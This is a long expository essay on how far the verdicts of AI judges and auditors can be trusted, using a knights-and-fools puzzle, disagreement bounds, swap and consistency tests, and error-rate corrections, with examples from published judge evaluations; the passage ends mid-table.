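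Suppose a source is either perfect or a guesser that is right about half the time, and you are 50% sure that it is perfect. You should then be about 75% confident in each of its answers, and any more confidence is a step toward bootstrapping. For example, if you are 90% confident in each of a long series of answers, you expect about 90% of them to be right. That makes sense only if you are 80% sure that the source is perfect, and you haven't checked any answers that could justify raising your confidence from 50%.

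The formula gives the right confidence in an answer if both possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the source's errors don't favour one of them. The second condition fails when a source answers questions about itself.

### Asking a source about itself

A fuel gauge shows only the fuel level, but people and language models can also answer questions about their own reliability. Barnett calls relying on a source's own claim to be reliable "self-verification". Unlike in bootstrapping, the answer could have been unfavourable, so a favourable one may be some evidence that the source is reliable.

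In Barnett's example, Carol visits an island where each inhabitant is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. As far as Carol can tell, each islander is equally likely to be either. Islander A tells her that islander B is a knight, and then that A is a knight too. Carol should be 75% confident in what A says about B but only 67% confident in what A says about A, even though A is equally reliable on both questions.

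Suppose there are 100 knights and 100 fools, and Carol asks each of them, "Are you a knight?" All 100 knights say yes, and so do about 50 of the fools, so about two thirds of the 150 claims to be a knight are true. Now suppose she asks each islander about another islander, chosen at random. About 50 knights say "knight", all correctly, and so do about 50 fools, half of them correctly, so about three quarters of these 100 claims are true.

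All the errors on this island come from fools. When fools are wrong about someone else, they sometimes call a fool a knight and sometimes a knight a fool, but when they are wrong about themselves, they always claim to be knights. False claims are therefore concentrated among the self-recommendations, an effect that Barnett calls selection bias.

Barnett notes in passing that a source's testimony against itself is correspondingly more credible. On Carol's island, about 50 islanders told her that they were not knights, and all of them are fools, because a knight would never say that. Carol can therefore be certain that A is a fool if A says "I am a fool", but she should be only 75% confident that B is a fool if A says "B is a fool".

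Carol can be certain what A is from A's answer, even if A is a fool who answered at random, because she isn't taking A's word for it. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) describes treating people as thermometers, which means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. Carol does something similar with A's answer. Her evidence also meets the condition at the end of the last section, because it is the fact that A gave this answer, which doesn't become doubtful if A turns out to be a fool.

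Real sources are never perfect, so suppose that the knights are right only 90% of the time, including about themselves. When Carol asks the 200 islanders what they are, 10 knights mistakenly say "I am a fool", and so do 50 fools. Since 50 of these 60 islanders are fools, the answer raises the probability that the speaker is a fool from 50% to about 83%. If an islander calls someone else a fool, the probability that the accusation is true is only the islanders' average reliability, which is ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%.

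| What the islander says | Probability that it is true if knights are always right | Probability that it is true if knights are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a knight" | 67% | 64% |
| "That other islander is a knight" | 75% | 70% |
| "That other islander is a fool" | 75% | 70% |
| "I am a fool" | 100% | 83% |

The 83% already allows for the possibility that A is a fool who answered at random, so if Carol discounted what A told her after concluding that A is probably a fool, she would be counting the same fact twice. A's expected reliability has now dropped to 57%, but that figure applies to whatever A says next.

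"I am a fool" is much stronger evidence about the speaker than "I am a knight". A fool is five times as likely as a knight to say the first (50% against 10%), while a knight is less than twice as likely as a fool to say the second (90% against 50%). Even a knight who was always right would be only twice as likely as a fool to say "I am a knight", because fools say it half the time. But if knights were right 99% of the time, a fool would be 50 times as likely as a knight to say "I am a fool".

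Even strong evidence can leave a conclusion improbable if it was improbable to begin with. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 islanders are fools and that the knights are right 90% of the time. Then 90 knights and 50 fools will say "I am a fool", and the statement is true of only 36% of the people who make it. For a claim p about someone else that was not an even bet beforehand, Barnett gives this formula:

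Pr(p, given that the source says p) = ER × Pr(p) / [ER × Pr(p) + (1 − ER) × Pr(not p)]

On this island the expected reliability is 86%, so when one islander calls another a fool, the probability that the second is a fool rises from 10% to 41%. That is slightly more than the 36% for islanders who call themselves fools, which reverses the order in the table. The order reverses because the accuser is probably a knight, whereas people who call themselves fools have given Carol a reason to doubt them.

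### Sources that are always wrong, and sources that are modest

A source can be worse than the guessers considered so far. For example, an AI judge would be worse if its software swapped the labels of the two answers. An islander who always answers wrongly is traditionally called a knave.

Suppose the island has 100 perfect knights, 100 fools and 100 knaves. If we ask them all "Are you a knight?", all the knights say yes, all the knaves falsely say yes, and so do about 50 fools. An islander who says yes has a 40% chance of being a knight, a 40% chance of being a knave and a 20% chance of being a fool. The islander's expected reliability is still 50%, as it was before the question. Barnett uses a case like this to argue that if a source is as likely to be bad as good, and equally far from chance in either case, almost nothing it says in its own favour should raise its expected reliability.

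Testimony against oneself holds up better, although what it shows can change. Anyone who answers "no" to that question must still be a fool. But suppose Carol asks, "Are you a fool?" The knights truthfully say no. The knaves falsely say yes, and so do about 50 fools, who are telling the truth. Only a third of the 150 people who say yes are therefore fools. The statement "I am a fool" is probably false, but it still proves that the speaker isn't a knight. If Carol believed the opposite of whatever such a speaker said next, she would be right five times out of six.

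Modesty does more damage to the value of what sources say about themselves. Barnett's calculation assumes that sources are as reliable about themselves as about everything else, but notes that people may not be, since they tend to overrate themselves. The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the island again has 100 knights and 100 fools, and the knights are right 90% of the time on other matters, but everyone has learned to be humble. Half of the knights now say "I am a fool", and so do 90 of the fools. Of these 140 people, 64% are fools, so the statement is now only weak evidence that the speaker is a fool. Only 60 people still say "I am a knight", and 50 of them (83%) are knights. These are the earlier figures with the roles exchanged. If humility made knights and fools equally likely to call themselves fools, Carol would learn nothing from the statement.

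In each case, the strength of the evidence depends on how often reliable and unreliable sources would each give that answer. A source's testimony against itself is strong evidence that it is unreliable when unreliable sources often give such testimony and reliable ones seldom do.

### A model that audits its own verdicts

Asking the judge whether it is good at judging geometry is the least useful way to have it audit itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he would say yes either way. A model's answer may likewise depend on how its developer trained it to describe itself. If the developer rewarded humility, both good and bad judges will describe themselves as fallible.

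Having the judge review its actual verdicts is more promising. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its judge is good at geometry, meaning it is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is guessing. The company asks the judge whether each verdict in a batch of its old geometry verdicts is correct, and counts the review as failed if the judge rejects more than a set number. If good judges fail this review 10% of the time and guessing judges fail it 50% of the time, the figures are the same as in the island example. A failed review raises the probability that the judge is guessing to 83%, while a passed review raises the probability that it is good only to 64%.

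Those failure rates are assumptions, and real judges could fail more or less often. A judge that wrongly prefers longer proofs will probably still prefer them when it reviews its verdicts, so it may pass as often as a good judge does, and its review would then be no more informative than Roxanne's. Another judge might reject verdicts just because someone has asked it to look again, which would have the same effect as modesty. The company can estimate the real rates by giving the same review to judges whose reliability it has already measured on questions with known answers. If 10 out of 20 poor judges fail, a failure is good evidence that a judge is unreliable when only 2 out of 20 good ones fail, but very weak evidence when 9 do.

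With suitable failure rates, a judge can therefore give stronger evidence against itself than for itself. But a failed review doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, and if the company already had good reason to trust the judge, it may still be more likely to be good than bad.

In most critiques, the auditor accuses a different model, so its report is like one islander's accusation against another. On the island where half the inhabitants are fools and the knights are right 90% of the time, such an accusation is 70% likely to be true. But suppose the company knows that the auditor and the judge are either both good or both guessing, perhaps because they are versions of one model. If the auditor then reports that the judge is guessing, it is in effect reporting the same about itself, and the probability that the report is true rises to 83%. The same would hold if an AI evaluator reported that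 AI evaluators in general are guessing, provided that they are all good or all bad and that a good one would seldom say so. On these assumptions, such a report is better evidence than an ordinary accusation, which contradicts the self-defeat objection that it destroys its own support.

The third condition for a sound critique is that its audit must be more likely to clear a reliable judge than an unreliable one. If the auditor would have condemned any judge, none of the above helps the critic. Before relying on a bad result, a critic should therefore find out how often the same audit gives that result for a reliable judge.

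## What do contradictory verdicts prove by themselves?

The audits described so far are only as reliable as the critic's estimate of their error rate, but some evidence of unreliability needs no such estimate. Suppose two judges answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and nobody has the answer key. One judge says yes nine times and the other says yes once. They must disagree on at least eight questions, because the second judge said yes to at most one of the first judge's nine. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they have made at least eight mistakes between them. At least one judge has therefore made four or more mistakes and is at most 60% accurate on these questions.

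If two judges disagree on d out of n questions, at least one of them has an error rate of d/(2n) or more. This holds however many answers a question allows, as long as only one is right. The bound follows arithmetically from the judges' recorded answers, so accepting it doesn't require trusting either judge.

In the company's case, the auditor rejected 170 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts, so the two disagree on 170 pairs and have made at least 170 mistakes between them. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 85 or more pairs, an error rate of at least 8.5%. That is half the 17% the company wanted to announce, and the error rate may be the auditor's rather than the judge's. But the 8.5% minimum holds even if all 170 rejections are mistaken.

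The same reasoning extends to a group of judges, whose average error rate is at least half the average rate at which pairs of them disagree. If pairs of evaluators in a group of ten AI systems disagree on 30% of questions on average, the group's average error rate is at least 15%. A critic can therefore use AI verdicts alone to refute a claim that these ten evaluators are 95% accurate on average. The self-defeat objection doesn't apply here, because the critic never assumes that any of the verdicts is correct.

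### Trying every possible answer key

Counting disagreements only puts bounds on how accurate a judge could be overall, and a judge can do well overall while failing badly on one type of verdict, such as ties. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a more general method that works out every score the judges could have, given their verdicts. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) presented an earlier version for questions with two possible answers.

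The method considers every possible number of yeses in the unknown answer key, which for the ten questions above ranges from 0 to 10. For each number, it calculates the highest score each judge could have got. If the key contains five yeses, the judge that said yes nine times could have scored at most six, by getting all five yeses and its single no right. The other judge could also have scored at most six, with its one yes and five of its noes right.

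| Yeses in the answer key | Best possible score for the judge that said yes nine times | Best possible score for the judge that said yes once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

If the company requires both judges to score at least seven, an alarm goes off, because no answer key, including those not shown in the table, would let both pass. If the company requires only six, the alarm does not go off, because both judges would pass under a key with five yeses.

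To find the possible scores, the method uses two kinds of constraint. One is obvious: a judge can't have more correct yeses than it gave, or more than the key contains. The other is an equation that every judge must satisfy:

yeses in the key − correct yeses = noes given − correct noes

The left side counts the yeses that the judge missed, and the right side counts its mistaken noes, which are the same questions. In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel, restated here in yeses and noes, a judge says yes four times and no six times on a test whose key has seven yeses. The judge can't have got three yeses and one no right, though neither number looks too high. If only one of its six noes is right, the other five fall on questions where the answer is yes, which leaves only two of the seven yeses for its yes verdicts to get right.

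A ten-question yes-or-no test allows 286 combinations of three counts: yeses in the answer key, correct yeses from the judge and correct noes from the judge. Once we know how often this judge said yes and no, 35 remain. Tests with more than two possible verdicts need more equations, but all of them are linear (they only add and subtract the counts), so standard software can search the possibilities.

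The method is simple because it uses only each judge's totals, but it can therefore miss obvious conflicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of two judges that each answer "A" ten times and "tie" ten times. Their totals match, so the alarm does not go off. But the judges could have disagreed on all twenty questions, with one answering "tie" whenever the other answered "A". In that case, at least one of them must be wrong at least half the time. Detecting this requires comparing the verdicts question by question, and the paper provides further equations for doing so.

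### Twenty-five comparisons from MT-Bench

Both papers by Corrada-Emmanuel apply the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark that people have used to check AI judges against human preferences. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was a panel made up of the benchmark's creators. For each pair of answers, the grader could say that A was better, that B was better, or that they tied. The panel chose A 5 times and B 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 chose A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* gives these totals to the wrong graders in places, but the list of individual verdicts in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* shows that the panel was the one that called ten ties. (That list gives GPT-4 five As and two ties, which makes no difference to the result below.)

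There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct verdicts among A, B and tie. Suppose the correct verdicts are 8 As, 9 Bs and 8 ties. GPT-4 called only three ties, so it recognised at most three of the eight, or 38%. If the standard is 50% on each type of verdict, GPT-4 fails under this division, so the two graders can't both pass. The alarm sounds only if at least one grader would fail under every one of the 351 divisions.

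Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any required accuracy above 46%, but the published totals don't support that figure. Suppose the answer key contains 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties. The panel could have been right on 5 of the As, 10 of the Bs and all 4 ties, and wrongly called the other six items ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4 of the As, all 15 Bs and 3 of the ties. Both graders would then be right on at least two-thirds of each type of verdict, so requiring 50% or even 60% accuracy would not set off the alarm.

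The actual threshold depends on the lower of the two graders' counts for each type of verdict, which are 4 As, 10 Bs and 3 ties. If both graders are to get at least a share x of each type right, the answer key can contain at most 4/x As, 10/x Bs and 3/x ties, or 17/x verdicts in total. It must contain 25, so x can't exceed 68%. Because the counts are whole numbers, the limit drops to 67%, and the alarm sounds only for a standard above that. An advantage of this kind of evidence is that anyone can check it without having an opinion about either grader.

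A silent alarm does not guarantee that the graders are reliable. Other human experts voted on the same 25 pairs, giving 4 As, 14 Bs and 7 ties. Measured against those verdicts, GPT-4 correctly labelled at most one of the seven ties, and the panel correctly labelled only one of the four As. Each grader fell far below 50% on one type of verdict, yet an alarm set at 50% would have stayed silent.

### When one judge contradicts itself

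A critic can show that a judge has made a mistake using only that judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge compares two summaries and prefers the first. The critic then swaps their order, and the judge again prefers the first, which is now the other summary. Changing the order can't change which summary is better, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

This gives a minimum error rate. Let f be the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, and let w be the share of the remaining pairs on which the judge is wrong both times. If one answer in each pair really is better, a flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict out of two, so:

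error rate = f/2 + (1 − f) × w

Since w can't be below zero, the error rate is at least f/2, but it could be much higher because w is unknown. A judge that flips on 30% of pairs has an error rate between 15% and 85%. These figures are averages over both orders, so a company that always shows the answers in one order might have a higher or lower error rate.

In the last section, a judge's review of its own verdicts was informative only if good judges seldom failed the review. We don't need to check this condition for the swap test, because a judge that is always right never flips its verdict.

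Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths because the judges favoured longer ones. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, which implies minimum error rates of 12% to 27%.

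In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favoured whichever summary stood next to the article, so they were not flipping at random. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came last, the model leaned towards the second summary.

Other studies report similar results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, so at least 16% of their verdicts were wrong on average. The best judge was inconsistent 24% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on 27,367 pairs of statements from replications of political science research, and about 9% of its verdicts flipped. When JEV gave its choice a probability below 50%, which was possible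 because it could also call a tie, 37% flipped. When the probability was above 95%, none of 12,103 did. The confidence scores are therefore useful for predicting flips, but a judge can be confident and consistent and still be wrong.

An even simpler test is to repeat the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question, and on one question 56% did. The minimum error rate here is the full 13.6%, not half of it. If the most common verdict is right, all the others are wrong, and if it isn't, at least as many verdicts are wrong. This assumes that Yagubyan counted votes for each answer rather than for each position. The order of the answers varied between runs, and the paper sometimes uses "A" for whichever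 answer came first. If the votes were counted that way, some verdicts that seem to differ may favor the same answer.

The two models also reached different majority verdicts on about 7 of the 29 questions, so one model's majority verdict must have been wrong on at least four of them.

The same idea works on systems that no human is good enough to grade. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. But it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20% of the 200,000 positions tested, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In that 0.09%, at least one of the evaluations must have been badly wrong, and any beginner can see this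 without knowing which one. The engine would still beat any beginner, so proving that a source made an error is no reason to stop relying on it altogether.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge that never flips can still contradict itself across several comparisons. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all its verdicts, and at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that chose at random would produce a circle like this in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are circular.

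In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for circles in four judges' verdicts on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, but these were unevenly spread. Between a third and a half of the documents produced at least one, and for fluency the proportion reached 67% with one judge. On the worst document, 30% of one judge's triples were circular, which is more than random choices would produce on average. A low overall rate can therefore make a judge look consistent on documents where it is close to guessing.

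One wrong verdict can create many circles, so even a large number of circles may prove only a low error rate. In a full comparison of n answers, each verdict belongs to n − 2 triples, so T circles require at least T/(n − 2) wrong verdicts. JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and produced 639 circles out of 82,160 triples. Each verdict belonged to 78 triples, so at least 9 of the 3,160 verdicts, or about 0.3%, must be wrong.

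Statisticians usually summarise the result as a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 if there are no circles and 0 if there are as many as possible. JEV scored 0.97. However, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect score does not show that a ranking is accurate. A program that shuffled a list of patients and then answered every comparison according to the shuffled order would never produce a circle. Repeating the test would expose this program, because its ranking would change each time. But a program that always used the same arbitrary order would be consistent both within each test and between tests.

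Real judges also do well on one test and badly on another. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide who should come first for housing or emergency care. Llama produced the fewest circular preferences on all four datasets. Qwen gave the most stable rankings when the researchers repeated the process, but it produced the most circular preferences on three of the four datasets.

### Agreement, blame and the right answer

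In all these tests, a contradiction proves that there is an error, but agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, because two judges can make the same mistake, especially if they are similar models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some of these shared mistakes. Two models are given a claim and its opposite as separate questions, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

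Checking for contradictions catches only models that contradict themselves. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. These contradictions prove 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are as consistent as correct ones and the test misses the errors. Across the study's 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only that at least 11% were. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would pass this test more often without necessarily being right more often.

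A judge can also become more consistent by answering "equal" more often, since a judge that always answered "equal" would never change its verdict. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries on separate criteria. When they also had the judges write an analysis before deciding and let them answer "equal", disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. But the judges now answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and chose the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. The researchers had no human ratings, so they can't tell whether the summaries were equally good.

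*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency and competence together. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in total darkness, and the paper uses the term for a judge's tendency to prefer one of two identical answers. Such a preference is always wrong, so this test, unlike the swap test, also shows which verdict is mistaken. The paper used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with better and worse answers labelled. Under both neutral and strict instructions, two judges compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with a worse answer of similar length.

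Neither judge ever preferred one of two identical answers. When one answer was better, they chose it between 59% and 87% of the time, and both did so less often under the strict instructions. Under those instructions, one judge called a tie in a third of its verdicts on unequal answers. Calling ties this often helps a judge pass a test with identical answers, but it also makes the judge miss better answers. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the better answer 89% of the time under neutral instructions, but it twice preferred one of two identical answers. In a larger run with 485 new questions, a different judge never preferred a copy, but on questions about following precise instructions, its strict verdicts favoured the better answer only 38% of the time.

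Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, likewise treat consistency and agreement with people as separate questions. They first check that a judge's scores stay consistent despite typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in its instructions, and compare it with human raters only if it passes. That order makes sense because a judge that fails the first check is unlikely to be dependable, but a judge could pass and still be wrong about everything.

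Contradictions also don't show which judge is wrong. In the ten-question example, at least one judge made four or more mistakes, but it could be either, and the table shows that each could have a perfect score if the other did very badly. Removing the contradictions doesn't solve this. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to eliminate the circles, but the repaired rankings matched human rankings no better overall than a simple count of wins did. For one judge, Mistral Small, the ranking by wins barely correlated with the human ranking (0.07), although about 96% of the judge's triples contained no circle.

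Finally, the proofs apply only if each question has a right answer. If two summaries are equally good, a judge that prefers first one and then the other is wrong both times, so the minimum error rate still holds. If there is no fact about which is better, neither verdict is an error. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Two judges may also be applying different standards, as the experts and crowdworkers who rated news summaries apparently were. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that an alarm may mean that the test is faulty or that no correct answer key exists. But a vendor that claims 95% accuracy can't use this defense, because accuracy also requires right answers.

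Under the fourth condition for a sound critique, critics who rely only on contradictions should claim no more than the minimum error that the contradictions imply, without saying which evaluator is at fault. If each pair has a right verdict, the company can report that its judge or its auditor is wrong on at least 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs. To blame the judge, the company also needs some reason to believe the auditor.

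## How much is an auditor's accusation worth?

How much the company needs to know about its auditor before blaming the judge depends on what the auditor contributes. The auditor may point out a flaw that people can confirm themselves. It may write test items for the judge, designed so that people know the right verdict in advance. Or it may only give its opinion that a verdict is wrong, which is all the company has for its 170 flags.

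### Flaws that anyone can check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that a famous conjecture in algebra was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that he had found a counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Few people would believe such a post on trust, but anyone could check the claim.

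The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. Such a map could therefore never send two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao writes out the counterexample on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026):

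F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the three points requires only arithmetic with fractions. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes more algebra, but Tao calls the whole check extremely quick, even though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

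Before doing the calculation, a reader could reasonably ask how often Fable's mathematical claims are right, because a source's reliability helps predict whether a claim will pass a check. Once the claim has passed, the source's reliability no longer matters, provided that a false claim would have failed. Even if 99 out of 100 such claims were false, the calculation would still show that this one is true. Finding the auditor's explanation convincing is not a check of this kind, and neither was finding the vendor's 1,000 explanations convincing.

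A model's unsupported opinion is different. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude a couple of days after the announcement whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

Checkable findings can also correct the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan, et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The researchers asked for numerical answers to avoid needing an AI judge to compare formulas, which they considered an extra source of error. At first they marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in each of these cases Astra was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Astra's answers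 showed the experts where to look, and the experts' own corrections confirmed that those answers were right. Because this review started from answers marked wrong, it would not have uncovered a problem on which Astra and the expert had made the same mistake.

If the company's staff check all 170 flags by hand and confirm 80 of them, the judge's error rate is at least 8%, no matter how bad the auditor is. A bad auditor wastes the staff's time and leaves more mistakes undiscovered, so the true rate could be much higher.

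Staff with less time can check a random sample of the flags. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the error rate is at least the share of verdicts flagged multiplied by the smallest share of flags that could be right. If 17% of verdicts are flagged and the sample shows that at least 40% of the flags are right, the judge's error rate is at least 0.40 × 17% = 6.8%.

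*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) uses a minimum of this sort to score models that combine conflicting versions of a program. Its AI judge first graded 292 results that people had already labelled, and accepted 65% of the acceptable ones and none of the others. If the judge is equally strict about new material, the share of a new model's results it accepts should understate the model's success. It is not certain that the judge is equally strict. In a smaller blind sample, where it graded a related question, it accepted 17 results from one group, and people rejected 2 of them.

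### Test items written by machine

Many verdicts, such as a preference between two essays, contain nothing that staff can check in this way. A critic can instead test the judge on items built to have a known right verdict. The critic then doesn't need to trust the auditor's opinion of the judge, but does need to trust that each item's intended verdict is in fact right.

Usami and colleagues tested for baseless preferences using exact copies, which are among the safest test items because two identical answers must tie. They left out pairs of answers that were only assumed to be equally good, because nobody had independently confirmed that they were. For short programs, they could go beyond exact copies by comparing two differently written versions on every input in a stated range.

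Testing for subtler faults usually means having a model rewrite the answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this from the research organisation RAND. Some of its rewrites, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or padding, should leave the score alone. Others should change the verdict, as in a "label flip", where the model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the grading rules. The researchers tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks.

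For three of the benchmarks, GPT-4o mini wrote the items and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked that they had the intended effect. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked the item instead, so it could have been approving its own work. Human reviewers then accepted every item without edits. The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of long records of agents responding to harmful requests. A model had to insert rule violations into 16 of these records, and human reviewers had to edit 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with the rewriting. Without those edits, some judges might have lost marks for failing to notice violations that weren't there. After the edits, three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

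The samples are small. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse, the judges' scores on label flips ranged from 30% to 70%. But each test had ten items, so the best and worst judges were only four items apart, a difference that could easily be luck.

Even with a well-made test item, we know the right verdict only for the planted fault. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) started with questions and source passages, and had a model change one fact throughout the passages. In one example, a basketball player's debut raised attendance by 35% instead of 48%. They then used a model and some simple text checks to run five tests on each altered set, including whether the change altered the answer to the question and whether any trace of the original fact remained. Of 300 sets, 275 passed. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three judged all the answers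 against the original passages without being told what had changed.

The judges flagged 85% of the answers that repeated the planted error. They also flagged 19% of the answers that avoided it, but when people reviewed 25 of these cases, they found no genuine false alarms. Most of the flags had picked up some other real error, and the rest involved mislabelled answers or were unclear. The judges' task was to report any factual error, while the answer key covered only the planted one. The reviewers did not choose the 25 cases to be representative, so the other cases may include genuine false alarms. Still, a critic who relied on the answer key would have counted correct flags as mistakes.

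### What 170 flags are worth

When the auditor gives only its opinion, the value of that opinion depends on the auditor's catch rate (the share of wrong verdicts it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct verdicts it flags). Suppose 100 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the auditor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
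|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

More than half of the accusations are false, even though the auditor is right about 89% of the verdicts. Correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the auditor flags more correct verdicts than wrong ones, even though it flags a much smaller share of them. The flags are still informative, because a flagged verdict has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for a verdict picked at random and 2.4% for an unflagged one.

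The company can't responsibly tell anyone that a particular verdict is wrong based only on the auditor's flag, but it could use the auditor as a filter. Keeping only the 830 unflagged verdicts would raise the share that are correct from 90% to 97.6%, though it would also discard 90 correct verdicts.

Filtering is one of the main uses that researchers have tested for meta-judges, the auditors that assess a judge's evaluations. Silva and colleagues' survey describes a system by Li and colleagues in which several models score each judgment and discard those below a threshold. The share of the remaining judgments that were correct rose by over 15% on JudgeBench, although the test covered only 350 judgments. The increase doesn't show how many correct judgments the system discarded.

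Other results in the survey are mixed. Wu and colleagues had a model answer questions, judge its answers and then judge those judgments, and trained it on the results. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but as meta-judge it still favoured judgments in certain positions despite attempts to correct for this, and progress had stalled by the third round. Ma and colleagues found that meta-judging resisted bias about as well as a single judge did, and modestly better for position bias. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking layers of models has "limited value", partly because meta-judging mostly checks evaluations for consistency rather than truth.

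### Recovering the error rate

Although most of the flags are wrong, the company can work out the judge's true error rate from them if it knows the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The flags come from two places: wrong verdicts that the auditor caught and correct verdicts that it flagged by mistake. If e is the judge's error rate, then:

share flagged = catch rate × e + false-alarm rate × (1 − e)

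Solving for e gives:

e = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the company, this is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%, which is correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the company's case, the auditor corresponds to the test and a wrong verdict to the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

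Lee and colleagues also show that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With the company's auditor, the raw share of flags overstates the judge's error rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when it is above a third. If the judge were wrong 60% of the time, for example, the auditor would flag only 52% of its verdicts.

The correction is only as good as the two rates that go into it. Here is what the same 170 flags would imply for auditors with different rates:

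| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated error rate of the judge |
|---|---|---|
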